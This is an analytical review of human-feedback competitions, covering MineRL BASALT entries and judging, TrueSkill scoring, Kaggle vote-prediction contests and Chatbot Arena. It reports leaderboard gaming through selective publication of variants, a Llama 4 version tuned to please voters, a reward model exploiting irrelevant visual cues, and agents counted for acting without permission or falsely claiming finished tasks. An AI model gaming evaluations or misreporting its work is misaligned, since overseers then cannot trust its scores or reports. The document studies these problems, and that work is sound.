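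IQ-Learn fits a single function and derives both a reward and a way of acting from it. GAIL trains two networks against each other, which is harder to get working. Unlike behavioural cloning, the version of IQ-Learn that Obsidian used also lets the agent practise in the game during training, so the agent can learn what its actions lead to.

Obsidian gave its network a memory of recent frames. According to Shah and colleagues, this let the agent learn to swim, which requires repeating one action for a long time, and to stay near a waterfall after making it and then end the game. Agents without the memory tended to wander off. The team did some hand-tuning. They deleted frames in which the human player did nothing, and let the agent end the game only when the network's confidence in that action was high enough. But they used the same approach for all four tasks, apart from the list of usable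 items, a few settings such as the length of the memory, and the training time.

To train an agent that builds bridges with Obsidian's method, someone would record people building bridges and run the training again, though nobody knows how good the bridges would be. With KAIROS's method, they could reuse the walking and some of the labels, but they would have to write a new sequence of steps. By that standard, Obsidian, the 2021 runner-up, had the more transferable method, and a difference of 0.06 in the average is a poor reason to prefer KAIROS's.

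NotYourRL planned an approach closer to what the organisers had in mind. The team combined learning from demonstrations with a reward model trained on preference comparisons, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, but it ran short of time and replaced the human judges with a rule. The rule always ranked a clip of a human player above one of the agent, and a clip of the agent above one of random play. Within an episode, it ranked later clips above earlier ones, because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end.

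The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks. Training on its scores made no visible difference to how the agent played, so NotYourRL submitted a network trained by imitation alone. That network took third place and had the best score of any entry on the animal pen task.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart, but that the differences carried too little information about the task. This could happen if people move the camera smoothly and a random agent jerks it about. A model could then sort many of the pairs by the steadiness of the picture, ignoring fences and sheep, and an agent trained on its scores would learn to look around smoothly. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that it is useful for training, at least when a feature unrelated to the task also separates the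 good clips from the bad ones.

The episode is not evidence about human preferences, though, because no human had expressed any. Shah and colleagues think that real human judgements would most likely have helped. The contest did not test this, because none of the top teams used the live human feedback the rules allowed. The first contest on learning from human feedback therefore produced some evidence about demonstrations and image labels, but almost none about comparisons, ratings or corrections.

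### A pretrained model for everyone

The 2022 organisers wanted teams to fine-tune a large network, which means training an already trained network further for a particular purpose. They supplied VPT, the Minecraft model that OpenAI had published that summer. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) note in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that the internet is full of videos of people playing Minecraft, but that these videos don't record the key presses that behavioural cloning needs.

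OpenAI's solution was to guess the players' actions. Paid contractors played the game while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the recordings at about 2,000 hours. OpenAI used labelled play of this kind to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player is about to do, because the result is already visible. If the view has swung to the left, the player moved the mouse to the left. OpenAI then used the model to label a huge collection of online videos, and trained VPT on them by ordinary behavioural cloning.

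VPT plays with the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person. OpenAI also trained versions of it further with rewards, and one of these obtains a diamond, which takes a long chain of digging and crafting, in 20 percent of its attempts. The baseline for 2022 was a VPT model that the organisers had fine-tuned by cloning recordings of the four tasks. Milani and colleagues observe that the 2022 entries could all find their way around, and that they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. These are the scores:

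| Entry | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
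| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

(The text of the retrospective gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which doesn't fit the table. GoUp's four task scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73.)

### GoUp, UniTeam and voggite

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. The team used a VPT model fine-tuned on the cave recordings for the walking. It trained several smaller networks to find the targets, using about 26,000 images that it had labelled by hand, with the largest shares showing caves and flat ground. Once a network had detected a target, a script controlled the agent for the rest of the task.

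The scripts were elaborate. When a network classified the ground as flat, the agent checked this by making test movements and observing how the picture changed. It could dig or place blocks to level the site, and if that failed, it looked for another. It then built the house from fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. To keep the walls straight, GoUp used the Hough transform, an old technique for finding straight lines in an image, and turned the agent until it was lined up. GoUp's house score was 1.11, and no other team's was above 0.04.

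In the BEDD dataset, Milani and colleagues break the judges' verdicts down into more specific questions. GoUp's winning script created waterfalls about as often as the human players did, but it did much worse on choosing a good location and on the quality of the photograph. Making the waterfall beautiful was the part of the task that is hard to script. GoUp had a different problem with caves: it searched in sensible places, but the network meant to recognise a cave was probably the weak point.

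UniTeam, in second place, didn't train an agent for each task at all. It used VPT to convert every short stretch of the demonstrations into a long list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar lists. During play, the agent converts its own recent frames the same way, looks up the nearest situation in the recordings and copies what the person did next. To measure how near two lists are, it adds up the absolute differences between their entries:

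d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

The agent keeps copying until this distance passes a threshold or 128 steps (6.4 seconds of play) have gone by, and then it searches again. A follow-up paper, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), reports that the search performs about as well as trained models and that swapping the recordings is enough to give the agent a new task. That takes even less work than Obsidian's method. UniTeam was better than GoUp at finding caves but close to average on the other three tasks.

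The third team, voggite, improved the cloned baseline. It ran VPT over all the demonstrations once, stored the results, and trained a small network on them, which made experiments quick. It gave rare actions more weight in training so that the agent would not overlook brief but important ones, such as pouring the water. It also added a few hand-written rules for how the agent's behavior should change after an important action. For example, once the agent has emptied its bucket, it should start climbing down to take the picture. These changes earned voggite the second-best waterfall score among the teams.

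### One team, two methods

KAIROS entered again in 2022 and abandoned the approach that had won the year before. Its new agent started from VPT and learned from demonstrations with IQ-Learn, the method Obsidian had used in 2021. KAIROS may not have got the idea from the contest, since IQ-Learn had been published separately. While the agent trained, people compared pairs of videos of its play, and a reward model learned from their choices, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. KAIROS trained the agent's Q-function both to imitate the demonstrations and to earn a high score from the reward model. Extra terms kept it close to the recorded actions and stopped it from changing too much between updates.

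This was very much what the organisers had asked for, and one of the contest's advisers gave it a research prize. It came ninth with an average of −0.36, slightly below the baseline, which anyone could have submitted without writing code. KABasalt, another research-prize winner that aimed to train a reward model on preferences, came eleventh with −0.38. It had spent much of its effort on getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software.

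It's tempting to treat KAIROS's two entries as an experiment, in which the same team on the same four tasks comes first with scripts and ninth with preferences. But too much else changed between the two years:

- The rivals were different, and scores only rank entries within one year's group. The 2022 agent may have played better than the 2021 one in absolute terms.
- The baseline was much stronger in 2022, because it was built on VPT. Falling just below it is no great disgrace.
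- The agents had to use a real keyboard and mouse interface in 2022, including the game's crafting menus, so the old scripts would not have run without changes.
- The team's membership had partly changed, and so had the judges.
- The 2021 victory depended on one task, which makes "first place" a shaky starting point for the comparison.

Combining imitation, reinforcement learning and live comparisons in one training run is difficult, so a low score may only mean that the team had too little time to get it working. Nobody ran a controlled test, in which one team would submit both kinds of agent to the same judges in the same year after spending equal hours on each.

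GoUp's win still makes the contrast more suggestive. It used essentially the same approach as KAIROS in 2021: networks to recognise things, learned movement, scripts for building, and a state machine to coordinate them. Different teams won with that approach in successive years, once with a pretrained model available and once without. The approach seems to explain at least part of their success, though both teams may simply have been strong engineers who would have done well with any method.

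### Whether heuristics sufficed

In the discussion under *BASALT a benchmark for learning from human feedback*, the organiser predicted that heuristics would not be enough, or would at least take as much work as a learning system.

If "suffice" means playing as well as a person, the prediction was correct, since GoUp scored 0.73 and the two humans scored 2.17 and 2.43. But nothing else sufficed either, so this reading doesn't help us choose between rules and learning. The prediction did badly on the more interesting question of whether rules gave a team an advantage over learning. The winning entry in both years depended on hand-written sequences of actions. Shah and colleagues had hoped in their proposal that making all four tasks count would discourage hard-coding, but both winners wrote a separate script for each task.

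The last condition concerns effort. The prediction is reasonable for 2021, because Obsidian's learned agent was nearly as good as the winner and needed neither 82,000 labels nor a script for each task. It is much harder to defend for 2022, when UniTeam, the best entry without task scripts, scored 0.13 against GoUp's 0.73. Anyone who claims that a learning system as good as GoUp would have been quicker to build has to explain why none of the other 62 teams built one in four months, even though they had VPT and thousands of demonstrations.

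The training limits partly explain these results. The organisers allowed four days of final training for all four tasks together, on a single, fairly old graphics card. This hardly affects a script, but it can badly hurt a method that needs a lot of practice in the game. Many of the additional teams in 2022 were probably also less experienced. Learning might therefore have won under more generous rules. Scripts still look clearly better on the house-building task, however. When Ryu and colleagues reran it in 2026, GoUp's agent succeeded in 91 percent of its attempts, and every learned agent they tried scored zero.

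The organiser's view of perception held up better. Entrants had to work from pixels, and neither winner tried to write rules for recognising a cave or a patch of flat ground. Both trained networks on tens of thousands of labelled images to do that, and used rules for what came after. The competition's premise that reward functions for such tasks are hard to write also largely held up. KAIROS and GoUp wrote down the behaviour itself, which turned out to be easier than writing a reward function for a waterfall or a house.

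## How far the human judges' rankings can be trusted

BASALT's rankings are good evidence about large differences, such as the gap between human players and every agent, but poor evidence about small ones. The clearest problem is KAIROS's first place in 2021, which depended on a single task and a detail of the scoring formula. KAIROS would have placed fourth under several other reasonable scoring rules.

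### From two videos to a rating

Judges who compared two videos could pick the better agent or call a draw. On the 2022 form, which Milani and colleagues reproduce in their BEDD paper, judges first answered questions about details. For the waterfall task, these were whether each player had made a waterfall, whose location and picture were better, who moved more efficiently and who seemed more human. The next question, which player was better overall, determined the ranking. Judges also wrote an explanation of at least 100 characters.

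The organisers fed these answers into TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed to match players of similar skill on its Xbox Live gaming service. TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a bell curve, with the estimated skill μ as its mean and the uncertainty σ as its standard deviation. In this model, a player's performance varies from match to match around their true skill, with standard deviation β, and the player who performs better in a match wins it.

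Suppose a winner W beats a loser L, and leave draws aside for the moment. The update is

c² = 2β² + σ(W)² + σ(L)²

new μ(W) = μ(W) + v × σ(W)² / c

new μ(L) = μ(L) − v × σ(L)² / c

Here c combines all the uncertainty about the match, and v measures how surprising the result was. The value of v is the height of the standard bell curve at t = (μ(W) − μ(L)) / c, divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. It is small when a clear favourite wins and large after an upset.

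*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) starts every player with a skill estimate (μ) of 25 and an uncertainty (σ) of 8.33, and sets the variation in a player's performance from game to game (β) at 4.17. When two newcomers meet, the standard deviation of the difference between their performances (c) is 13.18. Their estimates are equal, so the factor that scales the update (v) is 0.399 / 0.5, or 0.798. The winner gains σ² / c × v, which is 69.4 / 13.18 × 0.798, or 4.2 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. Their estimates are now about 29.2 and 20.8, and the uncertainty about each has fallen to 7.2. If they meet again and the same player wins, the estimates move by only 1.8 points, but if the other player wins, they move by 5.7.

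TrueSkill counts a match as drawn if the two performances differ by less than a set margin. A draw between two newcomers leaves both ratings at 25 but reduces their uncertainty, since it suggests the two are about equally good. If draws are common, the margin has to be wide, and a win is then stronger evidence of a difference in skill. Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), a free program for these calculations, lets users set the expected share of draws, and Lee advises matching it to the real share. With a setting of 80 percent, a match between newcomers would move the winner to about 31.3 and the loser to about 18.7.

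BASALT's organisers rated entries separately on each task and chose the pairs of videos that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the chess rating system, partly because Elo gives no measure of uncertainty. In 2021 they collected answers until the order looked reasonably stable. By then, a typical entry's rating was uncertain by about 0.7 points on each task.

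### How the formula picked the 2021 winner

The organisers combined the four ratings into one score by averaging the normalised scores, with the floor of 1 on each task's spread. The table below compares this rule with three alternatives, using the scores Shah and colleagues published for the ten teams and the baseline.

| Rule | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
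| Average without the waterfall | −0.05 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Average without the floor of 1 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average place per task (lower is better) | 5.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

KAIROS comes first under the published rule because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task, and fourth under each of the other rules. It stays first if we drop any single task other than the waterfall. Obsidian placed first or second on all four tasks but lost to KAIROS under the published rule.

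The third row is perhaps the most surprising. In the contest proposal, Shah and colleagues had planned to divide by the spread whatever its size, and Obsidian would have won comfortably under that plan. The floor of 1 made a difference because only the waterfall scores had a spread that large, compared with about 0.75 for the animal pen, 0.55 for the cave and 0.09 for the house.

The floor was still a sensible idea. The spread of 0.09 on the house task is far smaller than the uncertainty of 0.7, so the differences there are probably almost all noise. Without the floor, mina's house score of 0.18 would have become 2.0, and a team could have won the contest on houses that judges could hardly tell apart. The organisers do not say whether they added the floor before or after seeing the scores. It would be better to settle such a rule in advance, since here it decided who received $5,000.

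As a compromise, the organizers could have lowered the floor or weighted each task by how clearly the judges could separate the entries. These rules would have given different results again. More judging could not show which rule is right, because someone has to decide how much one outstanding waterfall should count relative to decent caves and pens.

Noise is a separate problem. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an uncertainty of 0.7 per task gives 0.35 for a team's average and about 0.5 for the difference between two teams' averages. KAIROS led Obsidian by 0.06. On these figures, there is roughly a 45 percent chance that Obsidian was the better entry, even under the published rule. This agrees with the organisers' caution about the order of the top three.

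The gap below the top three is more reliable, though still uncertain. NotYourRL scored 0.50 higher than mina, which corresponds to about an 84 percent chance that it was really better. KAIROS's lead on the waterfall task is much more certain. It scored 2.6 points higher than the next team, more than two and a half times the uncertainty in the difference. The 2021 judging is therefore much stronger evidence that KAIROS made the best waterfalls than that it had the best entry overall.

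GoUp, the 2022 winner, stays first whichever task we leave out. But without the cave task, voggite moves from third to second, 0.03 ahead of UniTeam. The organisers paid UniTeam $4,000 and voggite $3,000.

### Who the judges were

Shah and colleagues based the final 2021 ranking on the judgments of eight contractors. With so few judges, one person's taste can noticeably affect the result. A judge who loves tall waterfalls, for example, would favor the same entry repeatedly, and TrueSkill would count each of those answers as separate evidence of skill.

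The 2022 organisers hired judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Applicants needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an approval rate of 99 percent, and had to pass a short Minecraft quiz, which asked, for example, which creatures can hurt a player. In their retrospective on that contest, Milani and colleagues report 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers. About ten workers gave over 100 answers each, but none gave more than about a tenth of the total.

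The organisers had thrown out another 417 answers, or 12 percent of the total, largely by reading the written explanations and looking for duplicates and irrelevant text. They found the explanations very helpful for this and recommend them to other contests. This is a good way to catch people who click at random, and the explanations that Milani and colleagues reprint do show judges paying attention. One judge wrote that an agent "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". But the filter can only detect carelessness, so it would pass a careful judge with unusual taste, or one who misunderstood what makes a pen acceptable but explained the mistaken judgement at length.

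Some judges may also have skipped parts of the videos. The organisers expected an answer to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, but the average answer took just over five. Judges spent about six minutes on a pair of house videos, although an agent has up to twelve minutes to build a house. Some agents stop early, and a judge can quickly tell when an agent is walking into a wall. But unless the videos were short or sped up, many judges can't have watched them in full.

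Good judging also took a lot of money and time. In 2022 the organisers spent $14,849 on judging 17 players, or more than $870 each, compared with the roughly $100 planned in 2021. The 2021 schedule allowed two weeks for judging, but the organisers finished only about a week before the December workshop. They advised future contests to allow three months between the deadline and the workshop.

They do not report how often two judges agreed about the same pair of videos, which would be the most direct check on the judging. The 2022 answers are public, so other researchers may be able to calculate it.

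### Why so many matches ended in a draw

In 2021, judges called a draw in 80 percent of matches, which fits with the small differences between the agents' ratings. Finding caves was one of Obsidian's best tasks, and its rating there was 1.3 points above the baseline's. If the organisers kept TrueSkill's default settings, that lead means Obsidian would perform better than the baseline only about 59 percent of the time.

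Draws were much rarer in 2022:

| Task | Answers | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 201 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% |
| Pen | 914 | 404 | 44% |
| House | 731 | 320 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues consider this an advantage of the new setup, but they warn that the change of judges may explain it. Contractors who judge one pair after another might call a draw whenever neither agent finishes the task, while a worker who has just answered six questions about the details may have found a reason to prefer one agent. The agents had also improved, which may also have contributed.

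The drop in draws may also have come from a change in the players. The 2022 judges also saw two human experts and an agent that acted at random, and it is easy to choose between an expert and almost any agent. Of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 players, 45 include a human or the random agent. These pairs could account for a good part of the drop even if the judges were as decisive as in 2021. We can't tell from the totals, but someone could check by recounting the draws using only pairs of ordinary entries.

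The pen and house tasks had the most draws in 2022, presumably because most agents failed at them in similar ways. When two agents fail, a judge who doesn't call a draw has to compare something other than success. One judge preferred an agent that had not finished its waterfall because it seemed able to get around, while the other agent could not climb the mountain. This is a reasonable way to choose, but positions in the lower half of the table may therefore depend more on how well agents get around than on how well they build.

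### More answers, but the same few videos

The organisers tried to reduce noise by collecting more answers from the judges, including extra ones in 2022 for the pen-building and house-building tasks. More answers help with disagreement between judges, but they do less to show how an agent would perform in a Minecraft world where it hasn't been tested.

The two human experts played each task in the same ten test worlds as the agents. On average, each player appeared in about 90 matches per task. If each player made one recording per world, judges saw every recording about nine times. Suppose an agent happened to start next to a cave in two of the ten worlds. Additional judges would see the same lucky starts, and TrueSkill's uncertainty about the agent's rating would keep shrinking even though the rating partly reflected luck.

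Comparing agents in the same world reduces this problem, because an easy start is easy for both, but a particular hillside may still suit the way one agent climbs and trap the other. The uncertainty about an agent's general performance is therefore larger than the 0.7 points reported for 2021, and the 45 percent estimate for Obsidian should, if anything, move closer to 50 percent. Twenty more worlds would probably have helped more than several hundred more answers about the original ten.

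### The public leaderboard of 2021

The public leaderboard was the closest thing to a second evaluation of the 2021 entries, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. After their first submission, entrants had to judge other teams' agents each time they submitted a new version, and AIcrowd offered a $500 lottery to encourage more people to take part. AIcrowd brought in paid contractors for the final round partly because it was worried about sabotage, since entrants have a motive to mark down their rivals.

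This disagreement does not show that the final ranking was wrong. Even paid judges declared draws 80 percent of the time, so the few votes per agent on the public leaderboard would reveal very little. But the misleading leaderboard hurt the teams. They had no reward function, so it was one of their few ways to find out whether a change had helped, and a team could have dropped a good idea because of a handful of votes. The organisers list the leaderboard's inaccuracy among the likely reasons why fewer people took part than in the related Diamond contest, and they recommend that future contests either make the public ranking accurate or remove it.

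### What the rankings support

The most secure finding is that expert humans were far better than any agent in 2022. On every task, the lower-scoring of the two humans scored well above the best agent. The gap was smallest on the waterfall task, where the scores were 1.94 and 1.21. Reordering a few answers or dropping a task would not change this finding. The judges' written explanations also support it. A tone-classification program rated about 92 percent of them positive when a human was in the pair, compared with 63 to 74 percent for the four agents that Milani and colleagues analysed.

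However, both of these humans co-wrote the BEDD paper, so they knew the tasks better than a typical player would. When Goecks and colleagues compared KAIROS's 2021 agent with ordinary recordings from the contest, their judges preferred the agent's waterfalls. The 2022 result therefore applies to skilled people who knew what the task required, and agents may be closer to a casual player who gets bored partway through the task.

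The rankings also support a leading group in each year. In 2021, Obsidian and NotYourRL are in that group under every rule in the table above, while KAIROS is in it only if its waterfall result is weighted heavily. In 2022, GoUp was clearly the best agent overall, and UniTeam and voggite were probably next.

Further down the ranking, the order means very little. Eight teams in the published 2022 table, including KAIROS, have averages between −0.15 and −0.38, with the baseline in the middle. It's fair to conclude that the judges saw no advantage over the baseline in KAIROS's preference-based agent, but not that learning from preferences made the agent worse.

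Comparing scores across the two years would be misleading, as the baselines show. The 2022 baseline was a much stronger agent than the 2021 baseline, yet it scored lower, at −0.32 against −0.21. Its competitors had also improved, and the 2022 scale apparently included the human experts, who raised the average. The organisers could have linked the two scales by adapting some of the 2021 agents to the new controls and entering them again.

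## Contests over human preferences between chatbot answers

The 2022 BASALT ranking used about three thousand human comparisons. Contests over chatbots collect far more, since reading two answers takes much less time than watching two videos of someone building a house. Most of these comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or calls a tie. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site collected over 240,000 votes in its first months, and these agreed well with the judgements of expert raters.

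Kaggle has used the Arena's votes for contests in which entrants write programs to predict which answer a person preferred. The Arena's ranking is also an ongoing contest between the chatbots.

### Predicting the vote

In May 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the Arena, announced the first prediction contest on Kaggle, with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants received more than 55,000 conversations with over 70 models, along with the users' votes, and Kaggle tested their programs on 25,000 hidden examples. LMSYS suggested that the contest could also serve as a testbed for reward models, which also predict preferences.

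The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips. Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the actual vote. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it as

loss = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

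Suppose the program gives answer A a score r of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The predicted chance that a user prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(0.4 − 1.2)), or 69 percent. The loss is 0.37 if the user picks A and 1.17 if the user picks B. A program that always predicts an even chance has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the user picks.

Suppose the prediction is exactly right, and 69 out of 100 people would choose A. The average loss is then 0.69 × 0.37 + 0.31 × 1.17, or about 0.62. Even perfect knowledge of what people like would only lower the loss on this pair from 0.69 to 0.62, because people disagree with one another.

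Kaggle also scored the contest by log loss, but with ties as a third possible outcome, which the basic formula does not allow for. A program that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores ln 3, or 1.10. Ties make up roughly a third of the Arena's votes, so a program that always predicts the usual frequencies does hardly any better. CLIST, a site that collects contest standings, lists a score of 0.99 for 79th place, which means that program typically gave the actual vote a probability of about 37 percent instead of 33. The entry CLIST lists in 1,231st place scored 1.09, almost no better than guessing.

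Some of the remaining loss comes from disagreement between voters, which no program can remove. Nobody knows how much, so it is hard to tell whether this gain, which looks small for a contest with over a thousand entries, was close to the best possible.

### What the winner did

Golubev, who finished 33rd in the contest, describes the winning method in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*. The method relied on distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the predictions of a large one.

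1. The winner split the training data into five parts and trained a large model, with 70 billion parameters or so, five times, leaving out a different part each time.
2. For each of the five, a much smaller model, Gemma2-9B, learned to match the large model's probabilities.
3. The winner then averaged the five small models into one. This was practical because the training had changed only some small add-on layers, known as LoRA layers, and left the rest of each model alone.

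Distillation gives the small model more information than the votes do. A vote records only that somebody chose A. The large model might assign a 50 percent chance to A, 30 percent to B and 20 percent to a tie, which shows that the choice was close. Averaging several models usually helps too, because their individual mistakes partly cancel, and averaging the layers left only one model to run. The third-placed team also fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models, judging by the code in *3rd Place Solution LMSYS*.

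None of these techniques is specific to the Arena. Someone with a collection of votes on medical advice could apply the same procedure to it, but would have no use for a BASALT script that places fence posts. The contest therefore provided much better evidence than BASALT about which learning methods work, partly because entrants had no obvious way to hand-code people's preferences. However, that evidence was for methods that already existed.

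WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, held a second contest, its 2025 Cup, on Kaggle from November 2024 to February 2025, with a prize fund of $50,000. Entrants had to build programs that could predict votes in many languages. WSDM wanted to use these programs as automatic judges because human raters are too slow and expensive to check everything. Developers often use an ordinary chatbot as the judge, but chatbots tend to favour the answer they read first, long answers, and their own writing. Training on real votes should reduce these biases, but the program also learns any biases the voters have.

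### The Arena as a standing contest

To rank the chatbots, the Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all its votes at once. It puts them on the scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S(B) − S(A)) / 400))

In the week ending 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Ties aside, a 24-point lead means voters would prefer the first model to the seventh about 53 percent of the time. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth. With scores this close, a small bias can move a model up several places, and companies advertise their places.

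In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of two million Arena matches to examine how companies behave in this contest. Many of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. They found that companies could enter several versions of an unreleased model anonymously, look at the scores, and publish only the best. Meta had 27 such variants in the Arena in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including the separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

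Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. The operators of the platform, now called Arena, replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that the policy had been public for a year. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published that March do let companies test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. But the operators also promised that future rules would explicitly allow multiple variants, so the old ones were apparently not very clear about this.

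### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a company enters 27 variants that are all exactly equally good. Each variant's score differs from its true value by a random error, and the company publishes the highest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that all 27 stay below z standard errors is

P(highest error < z) = Φ(z)²⁷

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. This chance reaches one half at about z = 1.95, and the average highest error is 2.0. So the published score is typically two standard errors too high, although no variant is better than the others.

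How many points that is depends on the number of votes. When a model plays evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known, and nobody calls a tie, the standard error is roughly 347 / √n points after n votes. That gives 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The average inflation from luck alone is then:

| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
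| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena estimates about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much higher figures from simulations, around 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and around 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers had simply chosen. Arena's estimate is closer to the truth for the effect of luck alone, but 22 points is still nearly the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026.

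Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself by entering the same Cohere model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores' margins of error overlap, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that may choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

Arena's better argument is that the inflation fades as new votes arrive, because votes cast after the company has chosen a variant are free of the selection effect. If the chosen variant's score was 22 points too high by chance after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 would reduce the expected error to about 7 points, and further votes would reduce it more. The early inflation still matters because a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days.

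### Llama 4 and the taste of the voters

Collecting new votes can't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing between variants that really differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be luck, but a company with 27 different versions can also find out which style voters like best.

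Meta's entry was the extreme case. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did so well on the Arena in April 2025 was experimental, and Meta released a different one to the public. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised to please human voters. The Arena published more than 2,000 matches and added the released version to the ranking. In a later interview, also quoted by Willison, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the released version had no such tuning, "so it's further down".

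Surge AI describes the experimental model responding to a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but not giving the time. The company checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Surge sells human judgements to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free ones. Its figure also conflicts with the good agreement that *Chatbot Arena* found between voters and experts. Still, the example fairly illustrates what voters may reward when nobody checks the facts.

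Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the contest is for. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, the operators wrote that if early testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Shah and colleagues argued much the same about BASALT's judges, whose opinions they expected entrants to aim at. The votes measure people's first impressions of two answers, which are probably related to what they want from a chatbot over months of use but are easier to improve with emojis. The operators' position would be reasonable if the votes measured those longer-term preferences.

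An experiment by Singh and colleagues provides some direct evidence of fitting to the Arena. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is judged by a language model rather than people, so the result may not hold for real votes. This objection weakens the conclusion about the ranking, but a gain mostly limited to one kind of test is what one would expect from task-specific engineering.

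The data also goes mainly to the large companies. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. Their figure for open models is close to Arena's, although the two sides argued over how little those models got. Singh and colleagues estimate 29.7 percent for models whose weights anyone can download and 8.9 percent for fully open-source ones, or 38.6 percent together, while Arena gives 40.9 percent for both.

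### The Arena's rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The October 2026 version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, follows some of them:

| Recommendation | Rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the results of anonymous tests only to the company |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, as far as capacity allows |
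| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such quota |
| Choose matches to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

A company can therefore still test 27 variants and publish one. But since September 2025, Arena has marked such a model's score as preliminary until the model gets enough votes after release. A company that wants a score on the board before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ, which addresses the Llama 4 problem fairly directly.

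Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many smaller repairs. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to matches between models that appear very often. In May 2026 it corrected for voters who favoured the answer on the left in one type of match. A newer ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) includes a measure of how well they respond to correction. Until September 2026 this measure counted only whether a model fixed its mistake after a user complained, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena then changed it to reward getting things right the first time. An annual contest would have to wait until its next edition, if it had one, to fix such a flaw.

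Arena is also moving away from votes. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, which uses records of real sessions to count how often agents act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. Clever formatting should affect these counts less than it affects votes.

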